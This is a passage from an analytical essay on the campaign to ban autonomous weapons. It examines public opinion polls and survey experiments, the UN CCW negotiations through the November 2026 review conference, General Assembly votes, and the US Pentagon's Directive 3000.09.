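Defenders of the name reply that the talks it is accused of obstructing would not have happened without it. The timing is consistent with this, since the discussions in Geneva began a year after the Campaign's launch. Solovyeva and Hynek do not deny that the Campaign made the issue prominent. The name's role in this is less clear, because Human Rights Watch would have had the same access to diplomats with a duller slogan. The name most likely brought press coverage and some ridicule, but there is little reason to think that either determined what governments did.

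### The Ipsos polls

The Campaign also wanted proof that the public agreed with it. In the handbook, Hunt told activists to demonstrate public support to show the "political saliency" of the cause. The Campaign's main evidence became three surveys by the polling company Ipsos, and it commissioned the second and third itself.

Ipsos described the weapons in its question without calling them "killer robots". It told people that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". It added that these differ from present-day drones, where humans select the targets, and asked how people felt about using autonomous weapons in war. The description is fair, though mentioning a UN review may have suggested to some people that something was wrong.

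In January 2017, 56 per cent opposed such weapons, 24 per cent did not and 19 per cent were unsure. India was the most favorable country, with 60 per cent in support, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2018 Ipsos asked 18,795 adults in 26 countries, and average opposition reached 61 per cent. The results for some countries that develop or buy advanced weapons, from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose …* (2019), varied a great deal:

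| Country, December 2018 | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | 12% |
| South Korea | 74% | 15% |
| China | 60% | 32% |
| Russia | 59% | 18% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 21% |
| United States | 52% | 24% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% |
| India | 37% | 50% |
| Average of 26 countries | 61% | 22% |

The third poll, of 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021, found almost the same averages, with 61 per cent against and 21 per cent in favor. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reported the highest opposition in Sweden, at 76 per cent. India was again the only country with a majority in support, at 56 per cent.

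Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, said after the second poll that public sentiment was "hardening". After the third she said, in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), that it had "not diminished", which was more accurate. Even the rise between the first two polls is uncertain, because the set of countries changed and the question may have changed too. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) mentions a slight revision of the question, but Ipsos later wrote that all three surveys used the same one.

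The Chinese figures are a further reason for caution. Opposition in China rose by 24 points in under two years, while in Russia it fell by ten. People rarely change their minds that fast about something they have thought through, so many respondents probably had no settled opinion and answered on the spot. Ipsos also warns that its online samples in China, India, Russia and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

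In the third poll, 66 per cent of opponents of the weapons said that they cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Fifty-three per cent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Rosert and Sauer had advised the Campaign to argue from human dignity instead of machine errors, and by these figures most opponents already agreed with them.

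Polls about a treaty found larger majorities than polls about the weapons. In 2019 YouGov asked Europeans whether their country should work toward an international ban, and 73 per cent said yes. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots* compared this with the Ipsos results and found a "clear and growing desire" for action, although the polls asked different questions and so cannot show growth. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, had Americans read arguments on both sides before giving their view. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments in favor convincing. After reading both sides, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for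 a ban and for an international agency to enforce it, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

### How far opinion bends

Polls measure opinion of a weapon in the abstract, without the purpose for which a government proposes it. Researchers have used survey experiments to find out how much that purpose affects public opinion.

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly. Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. This was awkward for critics who said that campaigners should leave such decisions to the military. However, a survey of a thousand people can't include many active-duty troops, so the result for them is uncertain.

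In a 2015 online experiment in the United States, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of Carpenter's question and then varied the circumstances. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, 61 per cent supported the weapons when the scenario presented them as protecting American soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, compared with 41 per cent when it presented them as offensive and no more effective.

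These numbers allow a rough division of the public. Suppose that the two groups of respondents were alike and that the favorable scenario put nobody off. Then, out of every 100 Americans:

- 41 would support the weapons even without a military advantage;
- 20 would support them only with one;
- 39 would withhold support in both cases.

About a third of the 59 people who did not support the weapons in the unfavorable scenario would support them in the favorable one. Because the scenarios differed in both troop protection and effectiveness, the change in support cannot show which mattered more. Support also rose when respondents learned that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons.

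In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios all favored the weapons. None, for instance, described an autonomous weapon that had killed the wrong people. She was right that the experiment measured how far support can rise but not how far it can fall. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, credited her with showing that opposition was widespread, but held that it depends on context. A practical point beyond the data also supports him, since a government that wants such a weapon will describe it in this favorable way, as something that saves its own soldiers and that the enemy is building too.

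Researchers in Prague and Germany later tested the kind of information that Carpenter had missed. *Mind over Metal* (2026), by Rosendorf and colleagues, followed an earlier experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). It surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying what they read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk moved opinion in much the same way in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference, which eases the worry that many earlier American experiments may have inflated approval by using terrorists as targets. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

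People who believe that a machine must never kill have no reason to change their answers when told how often it makes mistakes. The answers did change, so some of the opposition must be about errors, whatever reasons people select from a list. Better technology could gradually reduce that part of the opposition.

Some of it would probably survive. The 2025 review also reports a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, in which 71 per cent wanted their own country to fight with remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones. Asked which kind they would prefer an enemy to use on them, 60 per cent chose remotely operated ones. So a majority saw a difference even when they imagined being attacked themselves, which critics of the argument from dignity would not expect.

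### Polls of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. If another country was developing them, support rose to 53 per cent, and strong support doubled from about 12 to 25 per cent. Brookings had found a similar pattern in August 2018, when 45 per cent of Americans thought their country should develop AI for warfare if adversaries already were, and 25 per cent did not. Gallup called support conditional on other nations acting first. Several already were in 2025, so the higher figure may better predict how Americans would respond in a real debate. Both questions covered more than autonomous weapons, because an AI-enabled weapon can leave the decision to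 attack to a person.

Two American polls in early 2026 coincided with a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49 per cent supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21 per cent favored deployment. Many people evidently want their country to have the technology in reserve. That is far from a taboo, which would also cover development. It is also a difficult position to maintain, because a country at war would find it hard not to use a weapon it had ready.

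The other poll came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors limits. ARI headlined the results *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but respondents were less certain on one of the more specific questions. Morning Consult, which surveyed 2,200 adults in March, asked what the government should do if an AI company refused to allow its technology in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to ARI's *AI Military Use Survey* (2026), 41 per cent wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, 12 per cent wanted it to compel the company, 16 per cent wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the country, and 31 per cent were not sure.

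The broadest recent survey suggests that public opinion on these weapons is mixed. In January 2026 Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The defense system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89).

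Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system, while Ipsos asked about use in war generally, so their results don't show that opposition has collapsed since the Ipsos polls. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive weapon would probably have met more resistance on principle. An average near the middle can also result from a divided public. But the result fits Horowitz's experiment, in which the least popular scenario included the word "offensive".

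Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Those who agreed were no less favorable than others to military AI in general. They were less favorable to the autonomous weapon, but expecting AI to benefit society predicted people's views of the weapon about four times as strongly, and people with that expectation were much more willing to accept it. Unexpectedly, people who saw AI as risky were slightly more favorable to military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them think their country must not leave a powerful technology to others. The Gallup figures imply the same, though a survey taken at one moment cannot confirm it.

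### What disapproval has cost governments

One sign that a weapon carries a stigma is that its makers and users lose money or standing because of it. Poll numbers alone do not show such a loss. According to Human Rights Watch, most governments at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018 wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia used the consensus rule to block this, and Israel, South Korea and the United States also said that they would not support negotiations. Within weeks, Ipsos found majorities against autonomous weapons in three of these four countries, including 74 per cent in South Korea. Human Rights Watch reported no resulting loss to these governments at home, though it had every reason to publicize one.

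The polls help to explain this, because Ipsos asked people how they felt about the weapons, not whether the issue would change their vote. Hunt's handbook treats public agreement as proof that an issue is politically important, but voters can disapprove of something for years without acting on it. Most people have no direct experience of military technology, as Jungherr and colleagues point out, and fall back on their general attitudes when asked about it. Voters in Russia and China could not remove their governments over the issue anyway, and in India a majority approves of the weapons.

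Public disapproval is also narrow enough for a government to avoid. In every country that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, people were more comfortable with AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack during combat than with a system that kills on its own. An army can therefore stay within what most people accept by letting software find targets and recommend strikes while an officer approves each one, even if the officer has only a few seconds to decide.

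## The United Nations talks from 2013 to 2026

The United Nations first took up autonomous weapons as a question of human rights. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, asked every government to stop testing, producing and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on rules for them. Heyns granted that a robot would not kill out of panic or revenge, but he doubted that a machine should decide who dies, even if it broke the law less often than soldiers do. When the Council debated his report in May, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban.

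That November the parties to the CCW agreed, on a French proposal, to discuss the subject themselves. The convention was an obvious place for it because its parties had banned blinding lasers there and include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. But the move put the subject under the consensus rule. And because the convention covers only armed conflict, the talks excluded police use of such weapons.

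The talks were informal for the first three years. Diplomats met for four days in 2014 and for a week in each of the next two years to hear roboticists, lawyers and military officers, but these meetings could not make decisions. In December 2016 the parties to the CCW replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party and can make recommendations, but only by consensus. The group's first session was planned for August 2017 but did not take place until November, four years after the CCW had taken up the subject, because some governments had not paid their dues.

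### Eleven principles and a failed conference

Russia blocked treaty negotiations in 2018, so governments could agree only on ten guiding principles. They added an eleventh in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must check whether a new weapon is lawful. Others concern hacking and theft, or the need to avoid treating machines as if they were human.

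None of the principles agreed in 2019 forbids a weapon, and the main ones restate duties that states already had. The eleventh allows "human-machine interaction" to take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. A government could read it to mean that careful programming and testing are enough, even if nobody is watching when the weapon fires. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the military powers were ready to accept limits.

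Supporters of a treaty gained an important ally in May 2021, when the Red Cross called for new law. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. At the sixth review conference that December, most parties favored negotiations, but India, Russia and the United States were among those that did not. The conference gave the expert group ten more days of meetings to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". When the group next met, in March 2022, Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Russia's objections kept the session from opening formally, so the diplomats had to talk informally. Both the word "elaborate" and the tactic of blocking a formal opening came up again in 2026.

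### The rolling text

At the end of 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task: to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", though "without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's monitoring team. An element is a part of an agreement, such as a definition or a prohibition. The wording let supporters of a treaty begin drafting one while opponents could say they had not agreed to one. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it from session to session, so diplomats called it the "rolling text".

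The 2025 drafts had two tiers, the first of which would have banned any autonomous weapon that an army cannot use in line with international humanitarian law. For all others, the drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on the targets, area and length of an attack. The requirement of human control was the important part, since the ban would have changed little: the law already forbids such use. But the drafts left out a ban on weapons that target people, which the Campaign and the Red Cross both wanted. A treaty based on them would therefore have set a less clear prohibition than the treaties on landmines and lasers.

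Support for the draft grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted 76 such countries, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). The African parties had joined the supporters as a group.

The expert group's final session under this mandate began on August 31, 2026. By the Friday morning, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. On Saturday, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, called the text heavily watered down and accused both governments of chipping away at it. The 76 states had endorsed versions that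 were on the table between May 2025 and the start of this session, so their endorsements do not show that they approved of the agreed text.

The September text contained an agreed description of the weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. In WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and security, counted this as a success. He said there are few processes in humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together. WOZ fairly called the agreement very unspecific, but opponents of a treaty, who had long been able to say that nobody knew what it would cover, had now accepted a description of the weapons themselves.

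### The review conference of November 2026

Parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years. The seventh, from November 16 to 20, 2026, had to decide what would follow the expert group's expired mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. In October, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to negotiate for 25 days and have a draft protocol ready in 2027. A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention, like the one on blinding lasers. On October 23, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in each of two years, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

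A dispute over observers' speaking rights nearly kept the conference from discussing either proposal. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia now demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that any party be able to stop the whole segment by complaining. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda because of this dispute, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), also by Løvold. The United States, Britain and Panama criticized Russia's conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty, Russia and the United States, did not act together on everything.

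The dispute was never resolved. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). From Tuesday, diplomats discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public.

By midweek the Campaign, which now calls itself Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. About a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Over the following two days the proposed mandate nonetheless shrank, in the steps that Løvold recorded:

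| Date | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| October 23 | Negotiate, and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday, November 19, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol; then on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then on one without that presumption |
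| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" was the largest loss for supporters of a treaty, because an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. Løvold does not record who first proposed the change. The new word fits the positions of both main opponents, since the United States wanted voluntary norms and Russia held that existing law already covered these weapons. By 2:00 on Saturday, supporters of a treaty had given up "protocol" to win the two governments' agreement.

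The last two changes came from Russia, which reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The second objection is odd, because Russia had already joined the convention, whose full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

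These details come from participants in closed meetings, and Løvold wants a treaty. But Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition and describes hours of argument over a few words. The United States' role that night is less clear, because Russia refused every stronger version and American diplomats did not need to use their own veto.

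The supporters of a treaty may also have shown early that they would give way. WOZ reported that Wollenmann went around a reception on the Monday evening with a compromise on his phone, under which governments would open the way to negotiations and decide later whether the result would be legally binding. He showed it to a Peruvian colleague and then turned to the American and Russian representatives. This was a sensible way to seek a deal among 128 governments, but it also showed opponents on the first day that whether the agreement would be binding was negotiable.

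### What the new mandate allows

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. The parties will decide whether to adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has finished, according to the legal news service Jurist. The mandate allows a treaty but does not require anyone to work toward one. Any party can block the draft, its contents or its legal status.

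The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Reuters quotes him as telling reporters that "even in today's deeply divided world, multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". His foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more guarded, speaking of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

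The Red Cross regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Campaign called the mandate watered down, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Weeks earlier the Campaign had said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". No state rejected the text, although the consensus rule gave Austria and Mexico the same veto as Russia. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had explained why on the Friday, saying "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

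Judging by the earlier mandates, Thöni is right that the parties have never before agreed to write the agreement itself. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it is to elaborate an instrument. That is some progress, and slightly more than the alternative in Thursday's draft, "consider and formulate", which repeated the verbs of 2023.

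The verb may matter less than Russia's resistance to "negotiate" suggests. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. But that mandate named a convention as the product, and the committee could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The expert group's mandate does not name a convention, and the group cannot settle disputes by such a vote. The Red Cross's description is therefore more accurate. Governments agreed to write a document in two years without agreeing what kind of document it should be, and those that least want a treaty can decide that at the end.

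### Votes in the General Assembly

In New York a majority is enough. All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and it votes every autumn on draft resolutions that then go to the full Assembly. These resolutions bind nobody. Supporters of a treaty first used this route on November 1, 2023, the date given in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The committee has since voted on the subject every year:

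| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 5, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 6, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 29, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

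The Campaign's headline figure of 163 states comes from the last of these votes. Totals in the full Assembly differ somewhat, partly because some delegations miss one vote or the other. In December 2024, for example, 166 states voted in favor there, up from 152 the year before, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

About 160 states have voted in favour each year for four years, even as the resolutions have become stronger. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged talks in New York that were open to all states, including those outside the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports. In 2025 it called on the CCW to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations, and in 2026 to "advance to negotiations". Keeping that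 support is an achievement for Austria, which proposed the 2024 resolution, and for the other sponsors.

The most important change was by the United States, which voted in favor in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025 and 2026, after Donald Trump returned to office. Israel joined the opponents after abstaining twice, and North Korea did so after abstaining once. India moved the other way, voting against in 2023 and abstaining in 2024. Mali and Niger voted against the first resolution in the committee but have not voted against one there since. China abstained in both 2023 and 2024.

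Several European states also drew back in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among those that abstained in December. According to the United Nations record of the committee vote a year earlier, none of them had opposed the resolution or abstained then. Three months after the December vote, the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine treaty. The abstentions may have had a narrower cause, since the 2024 resolution also created a second forum in New York, which a government could object to without objecting to limits on the weapons. But the overlap between the two groups of states suggests that those most afraid of Russia had become wary of new restrictions on arms in general.

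Voting for the resolution does not commit a state to joining a treaty, and support falls as the proposal becomes more specific. While 163 states voted for negotiations on "an instrument", Automated Decision Research counts 130 that have ever expressed support for a legally binding one, and 76 backed negotiations on the actual draft. These groups are not strict subsets of one another, because some of the 76 have not explicitly called for a binding treaty, and many UN members are not in the CCW.

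Even 76 states are more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associated with a tipping point, and 130 are two-thirds of the UN's members. Their other condition, the support of some critical states, is harder to meet. Leading military powers have moved in both directions since 2023, and the American change matters more than the Indian one.

### A treaty outside the CCW

The majority could negotiate a treaty without Russia's consent. One way is to move the talks outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines and Norway with cluster munitions. Another is through the General Assembly, whose members can open negotiations and adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text with more than 150 votes in favor. The five states that opposed the 2026 resolution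 on autonomous weapons could not have stopped such a vote.

So far, non-governmental organizations have been much more open than governments about wanting to negotiate outside the CCW. The day before the conference, Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" modeled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Løvold wrote afterwards that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to act elsewhere. Reuters reports that some former military officials also want governments to be ready to leave. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, but this warning does not commit Belgium to anything.

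Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly willing to leave if the CCW remains blocked. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce anything and whether the majority then has the will to move. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait two years. Rosert and Sauer's objection that leaving would be premature has weakened since 2020, because 76 states have now accepted a draft as a starting point.

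The seven states behind the October proposal would be the natural core of a new process, and Norway, which had asked for a "strong negotiation mandate", might join them. How many of the other supporters would follow is less clear. Under the consensus rule, a government can call for a treaty without risk because it knows that Russia will probably block one. Pakistan, for example, has called for a ban since 2013 and told the November conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention", but neither Pakistan nor India, its main rival, joined the landmine treaty. The eastern European states that abstained in 2024 would probably stay out as well. A treaty might therefore start with far fewer members than the 98 states on the Campaign's list.

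The usual objection is that such a treaty would bind only states that do not have the weapons. The political scientist Adam Bower examined this objection in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which takes the landmine treaty as one of its main cases. He argued that a treaty can change what powerful states do even if they refuse to join, because they care about their standing among other states and have to explain conduct that most others have outlawed. The United States and other states outside the landmine treaty limited their exports of mines, spoke respectfully of its humanitarian aims and sent observers to its meetings. Bower claims that the treaty changed the standard by which others judged these states, though he did not find that they gave up mines.

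A treaty can also affect private companies. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The United States had not joined the 2008 treaty banning them, but many banks and pension funds in countries that had joined refused to invest in producers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect on companies that sell software, sensors or drones in several countries, which have many more civilian customers to lose.

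But Bower wrote before the United States sent mines to Ukraine and five European states left the landmine treaty. The restraint he described was real but weakened once some of these governments expected to need the weapon. It also depended on other states being able to detect violations. Outsiders can identify a mine once someone digs it up, but they often cannot tell whether a drone attacked autonomously. A government that stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons could praise the treaty's aims, as the United States did with landmines, without changing how its own weapons work.

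Leaving the CCW talks also carries a risk, because a treaty without the major powers would give them a reason to ignore those talks, where they have at least accepted a description of the weapons. Staying would be better if Russia and the United States were willing to accept even a modest binding rule on human control, but nothing they did in November suggests that they are. If the choice in 2028 is between a weak document that the two governments sign and a strong treaty that they do not, Bower's evidence favors the treaty, because a non-binding text that permits most current practice would give nobody grounds to criticize that practice.

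### What refusal has cost

Russia and the United States suffered some embarrassment from opposing a large majority year after year. News agencies named them as the states that had blocked a treaty, and the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and the Pope were all on the other side. Few governments seem eager to share that position. Most of the states that did not want to support the resolutions abstained, including China in 2023 and 2024, although a vote against would have had no legal consequences either.

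The opponents' arguments are also a sign of some pressure. In Adler-Nissen's terms, Russia and the United States reject the stigma. Russia said existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States proposed voluntary norms. A government can make either argument without claiming that machines should kill without supervision. Still, this deference to the norm is minimal, since it did not stop either government from refusing to negotiate.

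The American change of position is strong evidence that governments lose little by refusing. In 2024 the United States voted with 160 other governments, and a year later it joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against. Had it placed much value on standing with the majority, it could have abstained, as China had done. No government is known to have cancelled an arms order, withdrawn cooperation or imposed a sanction because of the vote. Many of the governments that want a treaty are American allies or buy American weapons, and they had larger disagreements with the United States in those years.

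In Geneva the majority made most of the concessions. The supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol", the promise of binding rules and finally the word "negotiate", because they feared that the conference would end with nothing. Russia gave up only the option of ending the talks. It may have accepted the final text to avoid being blamed for a collapse, which would mean that the majority had some influence. But continuing the talks also suited Russia, because governments waiting for the CCW are less likely to write a treaty in a forum where Russia has no veto. The majority could use this preference as leverage only by credibly threatening to leave, but in November its members agreed to stay until 2028.

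## The United States and its alternative to a treaty

The United States already had written rules for autonomous weapons when diplomats began to discuss the weapons in Geneva. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. American officials have since offered national rules like these and a voluntary declaration as the alternative to a treaty.

### Directive 3000.09

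The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A 2018 U.S. government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and even the function within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A commander who sends a loitering munition to hunt for radars over one valley for an hour could meet this standard, even though nobody will look at the radar before the munition strikes it. The Campaign's concept of meaningful human control would require that a person be able to decide on that particular attack.

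The directive is stricter about engineering. The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to counter it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. But the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing them to an acceptable level, and the Pentagon added that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

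Some weapons also need a senior review. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and three again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined first by the under secretary for research and then by the one for acquisition. They check, among other things, the plans for testing, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review. A modified weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what they approved, so a software update can be enough. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

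- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or particular groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at objects to defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at objects to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

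The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption. The Harpy would need the review if the United States wanted to buy it, because a general type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon that selects people always needs the review, since the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only objects. Like the Red Cross, the Pentagon therefore treats attacks on people as more serious than attacks on objects, but it reviews weapons that the Red Cross would ban.

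The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends partly on how soldiers use a weapon, so two armies could classify the same missile differently. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when its sensor switches on.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines. When reporters asked about the gap for cyber weapons in 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that other policies covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Horowitz is the political scientist whose survey experiment had found that support for autonomous weapons depends on context.

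The directive is not a ban, although many news reports have described it as one. Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The review may also have been little used, at least at first. Breaking Defense reports that as late as 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon has since refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the three officials have ever rejected a weapon. Congress can learn more, because it has ordered the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons,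 and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to disclose any waiver to it.

The 2023 revision also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. They advise a weapon's developers on whether it needs senior review and what problems might come up during the review, and they support the officials who conduct it. The group cannot approve or reject anything and has no members from outside the government.

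### The revision ordered in 2026

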